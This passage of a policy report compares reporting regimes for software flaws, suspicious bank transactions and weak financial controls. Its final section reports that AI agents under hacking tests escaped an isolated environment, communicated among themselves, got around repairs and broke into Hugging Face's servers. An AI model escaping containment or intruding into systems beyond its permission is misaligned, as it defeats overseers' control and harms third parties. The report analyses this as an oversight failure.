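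Both cases concern publication, or the credible threat of it, while reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are confidential. A manufacturer that reports only to a national team does not face the same pressure from customers and the press. The duty to warn users is closer to publication, since a notice to everyone who owns a popular product is unlikely to stay private. But the effect may be smaller than Arora and colleagues found, because manufacturers already have a strong reason to hurry when attackers are exploiting a flaw.

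### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

Disclosing a flaw can make a manufacturer work on it sooner, but it does not give the manufacturer more engineers. If a team can fix ten flaws a month and learns of eight, outside pressure can get each one fixed faster. If it learns of 20, the pressure mainly changes which ten it fixes first. This can still help if the published flaws are the dangerous ones, but a study that measures only patching times for individual flaws could miss the resulting delays in fixing others.

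The US National Vulnerability Database has had a backlog since 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database and adds severity scores and the names of affected products to the records of published flaws. Companies use these details to decide which patches to install first. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work, and by late May it had left more than 90 percent of the flaws published since then unanalysed, according to the security company VulnCheck.

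NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed that target. By March 2025 it was processing flaws at about its old speed, but submissions had risen by 32 percent in 2024, so the backlog kept growing. In 2025 it added details to nearly 42,000 flaws, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up with submissions.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every reported vulnerability. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are exploiting and flaws in software used by the federal government or in other critical software. NIST adopted these priorities after two years of backlog, whereas the EU wrote a similar threshold into the Cyber Resilience Act from the start.

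The backlog mainly affected the organisations that must choose which patches to install. Manufacturers could still issue patches, since they do not need NIST's scores to do so. But a patch only protects systems once it is installed, so a staff shortage at a public database can reduce the benefit of faster repairs.

AI has since increased the number of flaws that people can find. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found did not yet have a patch. Some had been reported only recently, so that figure does not measure how long repairs will take, but it shows how quickly discovery can get ahead of repair.

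A well-staffed manufacturer can cope with a large batch. That same month, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Volunteer projects have far less capacity. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. Because reports had become easy to produce, the maintainers faced much the same problem as defensive reporting creates, even though no law required anyone to report.

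The Cyber Resilience Act keeps most reports of AI-found flaws off its platform, because manufacturers do not have to report a flaw found in good-faith testing until an attacker exploits it. ENISA could lose some of that protection if it opens the voluntary channel without a good way to filter reports, although the Act lets national teams process mandatory reports first. Attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. The Commission told its expert group in June that models able to find and exploit flaws had raised serious concerns, and that it was preparing an action plan. If attackers exploit many more flaws, mandatory reports will rise too, but the Act will not require manufacturers to fix those flaws until December 2027.

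## Suspicious activity reports by banks

Banks in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union must tell the authorities about transactions they suspect involve crime. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to report one but rarely penalise it for reporting an innocent customer, which encourages defensive reporting, as with data breaches in Europe. The economist Előd Takáts has shown how heavy fines can produce so many reports that they no longer help investigators. American investigators still get more use from the reports than the extreme version of his theory predicts. In the United Kingdom, some reports start a deadline for the authority that receives them.

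### Reporting a suspicion

Banks send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to a *financial intelligence unit*, a government office that collects them for investigators. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to guidance from FinCEN (2025), a bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer is trying to evade other reporting rules. The bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts behind the report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

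A separate rule requires a currency transaction report for cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not. A customer who deposits $9,500 on each of four days avoids that report, but the pattern may lead the bank to file a SAR. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn a simple rule and stay just within its limits.

Penalties for failing to comply can be very large. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports over $1.3 billion in civil penalties for the year, from three cases.

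### Takáts's model

Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement. In it, a bank handles a single transfer that may be laundering and decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a high or low signal, and a high signal is more likely when the transfer is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.

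The government sees whether the bank filed a report but not the signal, and it uses the filing decision to decide how hard to investigate. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the government concentrates on the transfers most likely to be laundering. If it proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

As an invented example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports only these 180, half its reports are correct.

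Suppose also that the government does best by investigating each transfer hard enough that its chance of uncovering laundering equals the probability that the transfer is laundering. Where that probability is 50 percent, it has a 50 percent chance of uncovering laundering, so it uncovers 45 of the 90 reported cases of laundering. Only 10 of the 820 unreported transfers are laundering, and the government has a 1.2 percent chance of uncovering each one.

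Reporting the other 820 transfers as well would cost the bank $41,000, at $50 a report. It would avoid an average of 0.12 fines (10 cases at 1.2 percent each), so it is worthwhile only if the fine exceeds about $336,000. Above that level the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The government then learns from a report only that a transfer took place. With 10 percent odds on each one, it uncovers 10 cases instead of 45.

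A fine can also be too low to make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, the bank spends $19,000 to monitor every transfer and report the 180 high signals. This saves it about 1.1 fines, so each fine must be at least about $17,000 to cover the cost.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Correct reports | Cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under about $2,100 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | 0 | 10 |
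| About $17,000 to $336,000 | Reports high signals only | 180 | 90 | 45 |
| Over about $336,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

When the bank reports nothing, the government sees a 10 percent chance of laundering in every transfer and fines the bank for the 10 cases it uncovers. Monitoring would prevent nine of those fines, so it is worth its $19,000 cost only if each fine exceeds about $2,100. For fines between about $2,100 and $17,000, the model has no outcome in which the bank and the government each settle on one course of action. In general, the bank starts reporting low-signal transfers when the fine exceeds *c*/(*bi*), where *c* is the cost of a report, *b* is the probability that a low-signal transfer is laundering, and *i* is the government's chance of uncovering laundering that the bank did not report.

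Unlike in the queue example, the government in Takáts's model has no backlog. It has read every report, but the reports no longer indicate where to look. Hiring more investigators would not restore that information and could make the problem worse. If investigations became a third cheaper, the government would also look harder at unreported transfers. The bank would then run a greater risk of a fine, and would start reporting everything once the fine passed about $224,000. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will already be investigating more.

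### What the result assumes

The model assumes that a bank cannot convey in a report how suspicious it was, and that the authorities punish missed cases but not false alarms. It also assumes that the bank must pay to monitor transfers and is never certain about any of them, and that nobody can establish afterwards what the bank knew. Finally, it assumes that the government can commit in advance to a level of investigation.

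The first assumption is the easiest to question, because real reports include a written account. If banks could mark some reports as probably harmless, their more serious warnings would be easier to notice, but a bank worried about fines has little reason to do so. Better forms may help. British guidance from November 2025 puts more weight on structured data and a clear explanation of the suspicion, according to the law firm TLT's *Updated NCA SARs best practice guidance Nov 2025*.

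Formally, American regulators fine banks for lacking adequate procedures to detect and report suspicious activity, not for each missed transaction. But Takáts argues that regulators judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that later looked suspicious, which has much the same effect as fining it for each one it missed.

### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts's simplest remedy is to reduce the fines. He also suggests a safe harbour, in which supervisors promise that for a set period they will not fine a bank with a good reporting record.

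His more unusual proposal is to charge banks for each report. Every needless report makes the others less informative, and a fee makes the bank bear some of that harm. Suppose the fine in the example is $500,000, so the bank reports everything. A $50 fee doubles the cost of a report and raises the fine at which the bank reports everything to about $672,000, so the bank goes back to reporting 180 transfers. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole without losing the effect.

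Takáts expected technology to make reports cheaper to write, which would strengthen the case for a fee. If software cut the cost of a report to $1, the bank would need a fine of about $9,300 to make monitoring worthwhile, but it would report everything at any fine above about $6,700, so no fine could produce selective reports.

A fee suits banks because they mostly report other people's wrongdoing. Takáts treats the banks as honest informants. A device manufacturer or software company that must report its own failure already has reasons to keep quiet, and a fee would add another.

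### American filings and prosecutions

The American record up to 2004 fits the model. According to Takáts, FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid scrutiny, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

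These national totals cannot show that fines caused the decline. FinCEN began fining banks for failing to file SARs three years after prosecutions peaked, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Investigators may also have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks. The prosecution figures cover only cases where laundering was the most serious offence, so they omit drug or fraud cases where a bank's report helped.

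*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) offers a better comparison, tracking Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. In Takáts's model, these banks were probably still in the range where pressure improves the information. The result counts against assuming that any increase in reports after tougher enforcement is defensive, though it does not refute the model.

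In the United States, FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022 and fewer than 700,000 in 2004. Part of the growth since the 1990s came from requiring casinos, money transmitters and other businesses to file. Banks and credit unions filed a little over half the total in calendar year 2025, according to *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. Its count for all filers, 4.1 million, is lower than FinCEN's.

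The ten largest filers submitted about 45 percent of all SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). If those ten changed how they decide what to report, the national total could shift noticeably even if the law stayed the same.

### How investigators use the reports

In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, found that authorities investigated only about 10 percent of suspicious transaction reports further. TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations* gives a total of almost one million reports for 2014. More than 65 percent came from the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, so the 10 percent average is a poor guide to most member states. O'Donnell (2017) reported in *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs* that Europol's head urged banks to supply better data.

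Authorities investigated 10 percent of reports in 2014, a share that had barely changed since 2006. The number of reports had risen, so they must have been investigating more of them in 2014 than in 2006. The 10 percent figure is often taken as evidence of waste, but if the extra reports had been worthless and investigators could tell, the share should have fallen.

In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases opened by the US tax authority's criminal investigators had at least one SAR, currency report or similar filing associated with the main subject. Only 11.7 percent of investigations had started from such a filing, usually a SAR. These investigators mostly use the reports to learn more about people they already suspect.

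Other agencies rely on the reports less. FinCEN links SARs or currency reports to 38.8 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism. Subjects in the five FBI programmes FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 SARs, equal to less than half a percent of a year's filings. Many other agencies use the database, so the share of SARs that helps someone must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

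According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), this is because law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or whether the reports affect the outcome of cases, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports were useful. Industry representatives had complained about the lack of feedback in an earlier audit, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), saying that the reports could take a lot of work and that they wanted to know whether it was worthwhile. Some agencies did measure how many reports led to investigations, but they did not consistently share the results. Without feedback, a bank that wants to file fewer and better reports has to guess which ones to drop.

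FinCEN's own survey is more positive. About nine in ten respondents said the data helped them identify new leads or revealed something they had not known. But only about 1,400 users answered, and FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

### Reports as an archive

Defenders of high reporting volumes argue that a report nobody reads today may help an investigation years later. Suppose a bank reports odd payments to a small company in 2024, and no one follows up. In 2026, detectives investigating a fraud search for the company's name and find the accounts they need. Takáts's model omits this benefit because its government uses each report only once, to decide whether to investigate that transfer.

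Authorised users and agency systems made nearly 64 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025. Millions of reports about other people do little to obscure the result when an investigator searches for a name, but they do much more harm when an analyst is looking for suspects nobody has yet identified. The tax investigators' figures suggest that name searches are much more common, so defensive reporting probably does less damage than the model implies.

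GAO found that agencies do not track their use of reports, so it is impossible to say how often an old report proves valuable. The archive argument is also weaker for currency transaction reports, because GAO found that law enforcement agencies accessed only a small percentage of them. The $10,000 threshold for filing them dates from 1972. If it had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer of these reports each year since 2014.

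A report can help later only if investigators can find it. According to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, GAO found that more than 85 percent of federal law enforcement agencies had direct access to the database, compared with 54 percent of state agencies and 1 percent of local ones. Wider access would make existing reports more useful without requiring banks to file more. It would also expose more people's records, including those of innocent customers. One bank, for example, raised a false alarm about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

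### The British consent clock

In the United Kingdom, a bank can commit an offence by handling money it suspects comes from crime. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, it can protect itself by reporting the suspicion and asking the National Crime Agency for consent before making a payment. The agency calls this a request for a defence against money laundering.

The request starts a clock. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does not reply in time, the bank may treat it as having consented. If it refuses, the bank must wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend, while investigators seek an order to freeze the money. (The EU AI Act also gives regulators seven days to act after certain incident reports.)

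The default gives the deadline force. NHTSA's division chiefs could ignore their two-week limit for reviewing proposed investigations, but if the National Crime Agency misses its deadline, a suspect may move the money out of reach. However, every request has the same deadline, however small the payment. Requests peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. That is more than 400 each working day.

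The government responded by raising the value below which a bank can process a transaction without asking for consent, from £250 to £1,000 in 2023 and to £3,000 in July 2025. The head of the National Crime Agency's intelligence unit wrote in the agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* that the first increase had reduced requests with "no marked impact" on the value of the assets the agency stopped suspects from moving.

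The figures for the year to March 2025 predate the £3,000 limit. The IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners, reports that the agency received 57,666 requests that year, 45 percent below the peak, and denied suspects a record £382.6 million. The previous annual report put the amount denied at £240 million. AAT Comment reported that the average decision took 2.8 days, down from 3.11 the year before.

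The higher threshold cannot be credited with the whole result, because from April 2023 a levy on businesses also paid for nearly 400 additional investigators, analysts and other specialists across British law enforcement. Requests fell and capacity grew at about the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated in the figures. The figures do show that the number of requests can fall without reducing the amount of money stopped.

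The deadline also applies only to consent requests, which made up about 7 percent of the 866,616 reports in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* for 2024–25. The other reports have no deadline for action, and staff rushing to decide on a small payment have less time for an ordinary report about a larger one.

### Reducing low-value reports

American regulators have started to discourage unnecessary filings without changing the basic duty. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance telling banks that:

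- a transaction near the $10,000 cash threshold does not by itself require a SAR;
- they need not carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued;
- they need not follow the suggested timetable for repeat reports, which FinCEN had introduced in 2000 and many had come to regard as compulsory;
- they need not document a decision not to file.

The last point matters because having to justify each decision not to file can make filing the easier choice, which is the opposite of the effect of Takáts's fee. But the guidance did not change any legal requirement, and a cautious bank may keep the records anyway in case an examiner later disagrees with its decision.

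In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which would let banks direct more of their resources to higher-risk customers and activities. It would also limit enforcement. Once a bank had properly established its compliance programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious deficiencies in how it carried out the programme. They would have to consult FinCEN before taking some of these actions. FinCEN acknowledged that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

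The proposal resembles Takáts's first remedy because it would lower the expected penalty for an isolated miss. It would not change the SAR and currency report requirements themselves, as the consultancy K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* pointed out. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and both were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Large fines have continued. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its second penalty against the firm.

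Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the Treasury to go further and raise the thresholds for all these reports, using inflation as a guide. Doubling the thresholds for currency reports and SARs would have cut currency reports by 65 percent in 2018 but SARs by only 21 percent, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO. FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold in parts of the southwest border region, where cash-handling businesses such as money transmitters must report cash transactions of as little as $1,000, though it narrowed the area in September 2026.

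The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority was consulting on common reporting standards by July 2026, according to a headline in AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet*. A shared format could make reports from different countries easier to compare, but banks would still have the same reasons to file too many.

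## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act: reporting weak financial controls, phased by company size

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act makes companies report on themselves in public, whereas banks report their customers to a government office that must then decide which reports to pursue. Each year a company with publicly traded shares must say whether the checks on its own accounts work, and larger companies must also pay an outside auditor for an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies, phased in the duties over five years, starting with the larger ones. It postponed the audit duty for small companies six times before Congress exempted them in 2010.

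### Weak controls and wrong accounts

*Internal control over financial reporting* means the checks a company uses to keep its published accounts accurate. Suppose one bookkeeper at a small manufacturer enters suppliers' invoices, approves the payments and checks the bank statement. If she enters a $500,000 invoice twice, nobody else is likely to notice, and the company will overstate its costs by $500,000. A second employee who compared invoices with deliveries would catch the mistake.

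A *material weakness* is a gap in these checks that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the published accounts. The manufacturer must disclose the weakness even if the bookkeeper has never made a mistake, so the duty is closer to reporting a near miss than to reporting an injury. Managers may not call their controls effective while any material weakness exists, according to *Auditing Standard No. 4* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the same act to supervise auditors.

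Federal law has required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls since 1977, 25 years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required them to report weaknesses in those controls. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report came before the duty to act.

### Executives first, then managers and auditors

Section 302 of the Act took effect within 30 days of enactment. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the chief executive and chief financial officer of every reporting company, whatever its size, had to certify its quarterly and annual reports from August 29, 2002. They also had to certify that they had told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any material weaknesses, and about any fraud involving managers or employees with a significant role in the controls. The auditors and the committee could act on this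 information at once. The public report had to mention significant changes in the controls, including corrective actions.

Section 404 added two annual duties. Managers must assess the controls and publish their conclusion under 404(a), and the outside auditor must also give an opinion under 404(b). The SEC originally planned to apply both duties to companies with a *public float* (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of at least $75 million, starting with fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2004.

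In February 2004 the SEC moved that date to November 15. It announced the change in *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure*, which explains that the PCAOB had not finished the standard auditors would need. Five companies, including Microsoft and Costco, had complained that they and their auditors could not properly prepare for an unfinished standard with the fiscal year nearly over. The SEC approved the final standard in June.

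The extra months also gave companies time to fix weaknesses. Managers judge the controls as they stand at the end of the fiscal year, so a company that finds a weakness in June and fixes it by December can report that its controls are effective. The published weaknesses therefore exclude those that companies fixed to avoid publishing them.

### Six postponements for small companies

Companies with a public float under $75 million were supposed to start both duties in 2005. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2010) records how the audit duty ended for them. Each date below applies to fiscal years ending on or after that day.

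| Decision | Managers' report due from | Auditor's report due from |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | April 15, 2005 | April 15, 2005 |
| February 2004 | July 15, 2005 | July 15, 2005 |
| March 2005 | July 15, 2006 | July 15, 2006 |
| September 2005 | July 15, 2007 | July 15, 2007 |
| December 2006 | December 15, 2007 | December 15, 2008 |
| June 2008 | No change | December 15, 2009 |
| October 2009 | No change | June 15, 2010 |
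| July 2010 (Congress) | No change | Never |

Some of these delays had good practical reasons. Companies must assess their controls against a recognised framework, and the usual one, from a group of accounting and finance bodies called COSO, suited large companies better. COSO planned to publish guidance for small companies in the summer of 2005, but by September it had not released even a draft for comment. The SEC acknowledged doubts about whether a suitable framework for small companies existed.

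In March 2005 the SEC warned small companies not to treat the extension as a reason to slow down. Six months later it granted another extension. By then Pendleton County Bank had spent about $50,000 on consultants, outside vendors and training to comply with the Act, and expected to need another 1,600 staff hours to prepare for the control reports. Unlike companies that prepared on time, those that bet on another delay avoided spending money earlier than necessary.

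In December 2006 the SEC separated the two duties and gave each a loose readiness trigger. For the managers' report, it would consider another delay if it had not issued guidance in time. It issued the guidance in June 2007, and the reports began that December. At first, companies could "furnish" this report instead of formally filing it, which reduced their legal liability for errors, much as a penalty-free period would.

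For the auditor's report, the SEC said it would reconsider the date after looking at a planned revision of the auditing standard. The revised standard applied from November 2007, but the SEC still postponed the duty twice more. Since the tools were now available, the main remaining objection was probably cost, which a readiness trigger cannot settle. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 then exempted small companies permanently, about 4,700 of them by the SEC's count. They still have to publish their managers' assessment. (A draft of California's AI law also delayed its audit duty.)

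The Sarbanes-Oxley duties had fixed dates, unlike central reporting to the European drug database. But the SEC could move those dates, and the audit duty never began for small companies.

### Were there enough auditors?

The FDA and the Office for Civil Rights needed public money to hire people to read reports. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, each larger company pays its own auditor, so the capacity to check reports can grow without a vote on the budget. Training auditors still takes time, and so does learning a new standard.

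There is fairly good evidence of a shortage of resources in the first year. In November 2004 the SEC (2004) gave companies with a public float between $75 million and $700 million up to 45 extra days to file their control reports, citing "resource constraints at accounting firms". It also postponed for a year a separate plan to shorten filing deadlines, so that companies and auditors could concentrate on the controls. Even so, in the first 11 months of its 2005 fiscal year the SEC received 2,320 notices that an annual report would be late, 13 percent more than in all of the previous year. It did not say how many delays were due to work on controls.

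The shortage therefore delayed larger companies by weeks. The SEC gave other reasons for the long delays for small companies, but those delays must also have helped auditors, who would otherwise have had thousands of extra clients soon after the standard appeared. Starting with large companies also covered most of investors' money. The SEC noted in 2005 that the companies already subject to the rules made up the overwhelming majority of the stock market's value.

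Hiring more auditors would not have solved every problem. Many companies had to correct their accounts without anyone having reported a material weakness beforehand. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka examined confidential PCAOB inspection data in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls* and found that one significant reason was auditors' failure to identify the relevant controls to evaluate.

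### Repairs after disclosure

*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins, Kinney and LaFond, 2008) provides the best evidence that fixing weak controls improved companies' accounts. Accruals are amounts that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, such as a sale the customer has not yet paid for. Many depend on estimates, so weak controls can make them inaccurate. Companies that reported control problems had less reliable accruals, with larger errors in both directions, which suggests honest mistakes more than attempts to inflate profits. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed its problems, its accruals became more reliable compared with those of companies that had not fixed theirs. These companies may have been improving in other ways too, but the auditor's confirmation makes the evidence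 stronger than if it relied on the company's own word.

*The Failure to Remediate Previously Disclosed Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls* (Hammersley, Myers and Zhou, 2012) compared companies that disclosed the same weaknesses in two consecutive annual reports with companies that had fixed theirs. Weaknesses were less likely to be fixed if there were many of them, if they affected the whole organisation, or if the company had foreign operations, several lines of business or a smaller audit committee.

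Companies that did not fix their weak controls paid higher interest rates and missed filing deadlines more often. Their auditors were more likely to express doubt about whether they could stay in business. As the number of unfixed weaknesses grew, audit fees rose faster and auditors were more likely to resign. A company that cannot fix its controls may already be in financial trouble, so the weaknesses probably did not cause all of this. But lenders and auditors could respond to a published weakness without waiting for the SEC to read the report or act on it. This system relies more than any other described so far on people outside government who have both the information and a financial reason to use it.

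Some repairs do not last. By one estimate, companies later had to restate their accounts for 18.5 percent of the years in which they had reported a repair. Mendoza College of Business' *Time is on management's side, study shows* describes research by Imdieke, who analysed companies' descriptions of their repairs from 2004 to 2018 and found that the time taken mattered most. Companies that announced a repair in less than a year were more likely to have problems again. Pressure to fix a weakness quickly can therefore lead companies to announce a repair before the weakness is fixed. Under PCAOB's *AS 6115*, a company that wants to reassure investors between annual audits can hire its auditor to check whether a particular weakness still exists.

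In fiscal year 2025, 76 percent of the managers' reports that found controls ineffective came from companies that had reported the same conclusion before, according to Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*. Because this is a share of reports, not companies, it can be high even when most companies fix their controls promptly. Suppose 100 companies disclose a weakness for the first time each year. Sixty fix it before their next report, and the other 40 report it nine years in a row. In a typical year there would be 420 such reports, and 320 of them, or 76 percent, would be repeats. The real share also rose because newer companies with weak controls were dropping out of the filing population faster than before.

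Most of the repeat reporters are small companies. In fiscal year 2025, 37.3 percent of companies in the smallest category reported ineffective controls, compared with 3.8 percent in the largest. Managers cited a shortage of accounting staff or training in 83.6 percent of the reports in which they found controls ineffective. These companies know what is wrong and disclose it, but many may be unable to afford the accountants they need, and disclosure does not provide the money to hire them.

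The SEC has punished a few of the worst cases. Lifeway Foods disclosed material weaknesses in each of ten years, according to Mondaq's *When it comes to ICFR, the SEC will not tolerate*. It hired a consultant to help plan repairs but did not complete them, and it had to announce three corrections to its accounts. In January 2019 the SEC settled with Lifeway and three other companies over weaknesses that had lasted seven to ten years. WilmerHale's *Recent Enforcement Actions Underscore Importance of Timely Remediating Material Weaknesses in ICFR* (2019) gives the penalties as $35,000 to $200,000, which could be less than the cost of employing one more qualified accountant for those years. The settlements did show that the SEC could penalize a company for failing to fix a weakness even if the company reported it every year.

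### Costs and avoidance at the $75 million line

A company with a $74 million public float is much like one with $76 million, but only the larger company had to comply in 2004. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used this difference as a natural experiment. If companies just above and just below the cutoff differ in audit fees or share prices after the start date, the new duties are a likely cause. Foreign companies with a public float under $700 million could delay only the auditor's report, which provided a second comparison.

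Iliev found that compliance led companies to report more conservative earnings, as Congress had intended, but imposed real costs. Overall, it reduced the market value of small companies. According to the forensic accounting firm Sequence Inc., an earlier version of the paper found that audit fees roughly doubled.

These results apply to companies near the size cutoff. They don't measure the duties' effect on very large companies like Enron, where better controls might save investors far more. They also come from the early years, when costs were probably highest. Many larger companies told the SEC in 2005 that much of their first-year spending would not recur, and the PCAOB later replaced the original auditing standard. Share prices also leave out some benefits, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole.

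Some companies avoided the duties by staying small. A company with an $80 million public float could fall below the limit by buying $6 million of shares from outsiders, if its share price did not change. While the SEC was postponing the rules for small companies, some of those near the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands, and reported lower earnings and more bad news than comparable companies. Deliberate avoidance explains this better than financial trouble does, because a struggling company might also invest less and report lower earnings but would be less likely to pay out extra cash. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) discusses a related incentive to borrow instead of issuing shares, which would add to the public float.

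A sharp size limit therefore has a downside even for companies that never file a report. Phasing in the duty more gradually above the limit, or measuring size by something harder to adjust than public float, would weaken the incentive to stay below the limit.

### Raising the threshold

In 2011 an SEC study for Congress recommended keeping the requirement for an auditor's report for companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million, according to FindKnowDo's *Study and Recommendations on Section 404(b) of SOX for Small Public Issuers* (2011). But in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with a public float under $700 million and less than $100 million in annual revenue. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) describes both changes.

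On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row would still need the auditor's report, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that these companies make up 19.2 percent of about 6,000 companies but account for 93.5 percent of the total public float, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The exempt category would grow from 64.6 to 80.8 percent of companies, adding about 970, some of which are already exempt because they are newly listed.

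The proposal would concentrate auditors' work where most of the money is, but it would remove outside checks from companies that are more likely to need them. In 2021, 11.6 percent of companies in the middle size category reported ineffective controls, compared with 5.3 percent in the largest. Managers at the companies that lose the outside check would still have to publish an assessment, but no independent auditor would give an opinion on it.

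Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler size categories but objects that the proposal would turn temporary relief for new companies into a permanent default. Accounting firms have a financial interest in keeping the duty. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reported in September that the firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Paying private auditors to check the reports has thus created an industry that will defend the duty, though it also means that some of the best-informed defenders of the audits profit from them. The Office for Civil Rights had no such industry to support it when it asked Congress for staff.

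## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and American reporting rules

California legislators also considered requiring outside audits of AI developers, but dropped the idea before passing SB 53 in 2025. The law requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems, and a state official said the law did not require a report. California set its reporting threshold so high that its office may receive almost no reports, whereas the FDA's device office received more than it could read.

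### Detecting the Hugging Face break-in

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can act on its own to complete a task, for example by running programs or visiting websites. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them escaped an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

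| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages and internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| July 8 | OpenAI finishes its repairs, and agents get around them the same day |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
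| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The warning signs from late May did not reach the people who needed them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. They repaired the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. NHTSA staff had similarly missed the significance of the Wisconsin trooper's report on the GM ignition switch.

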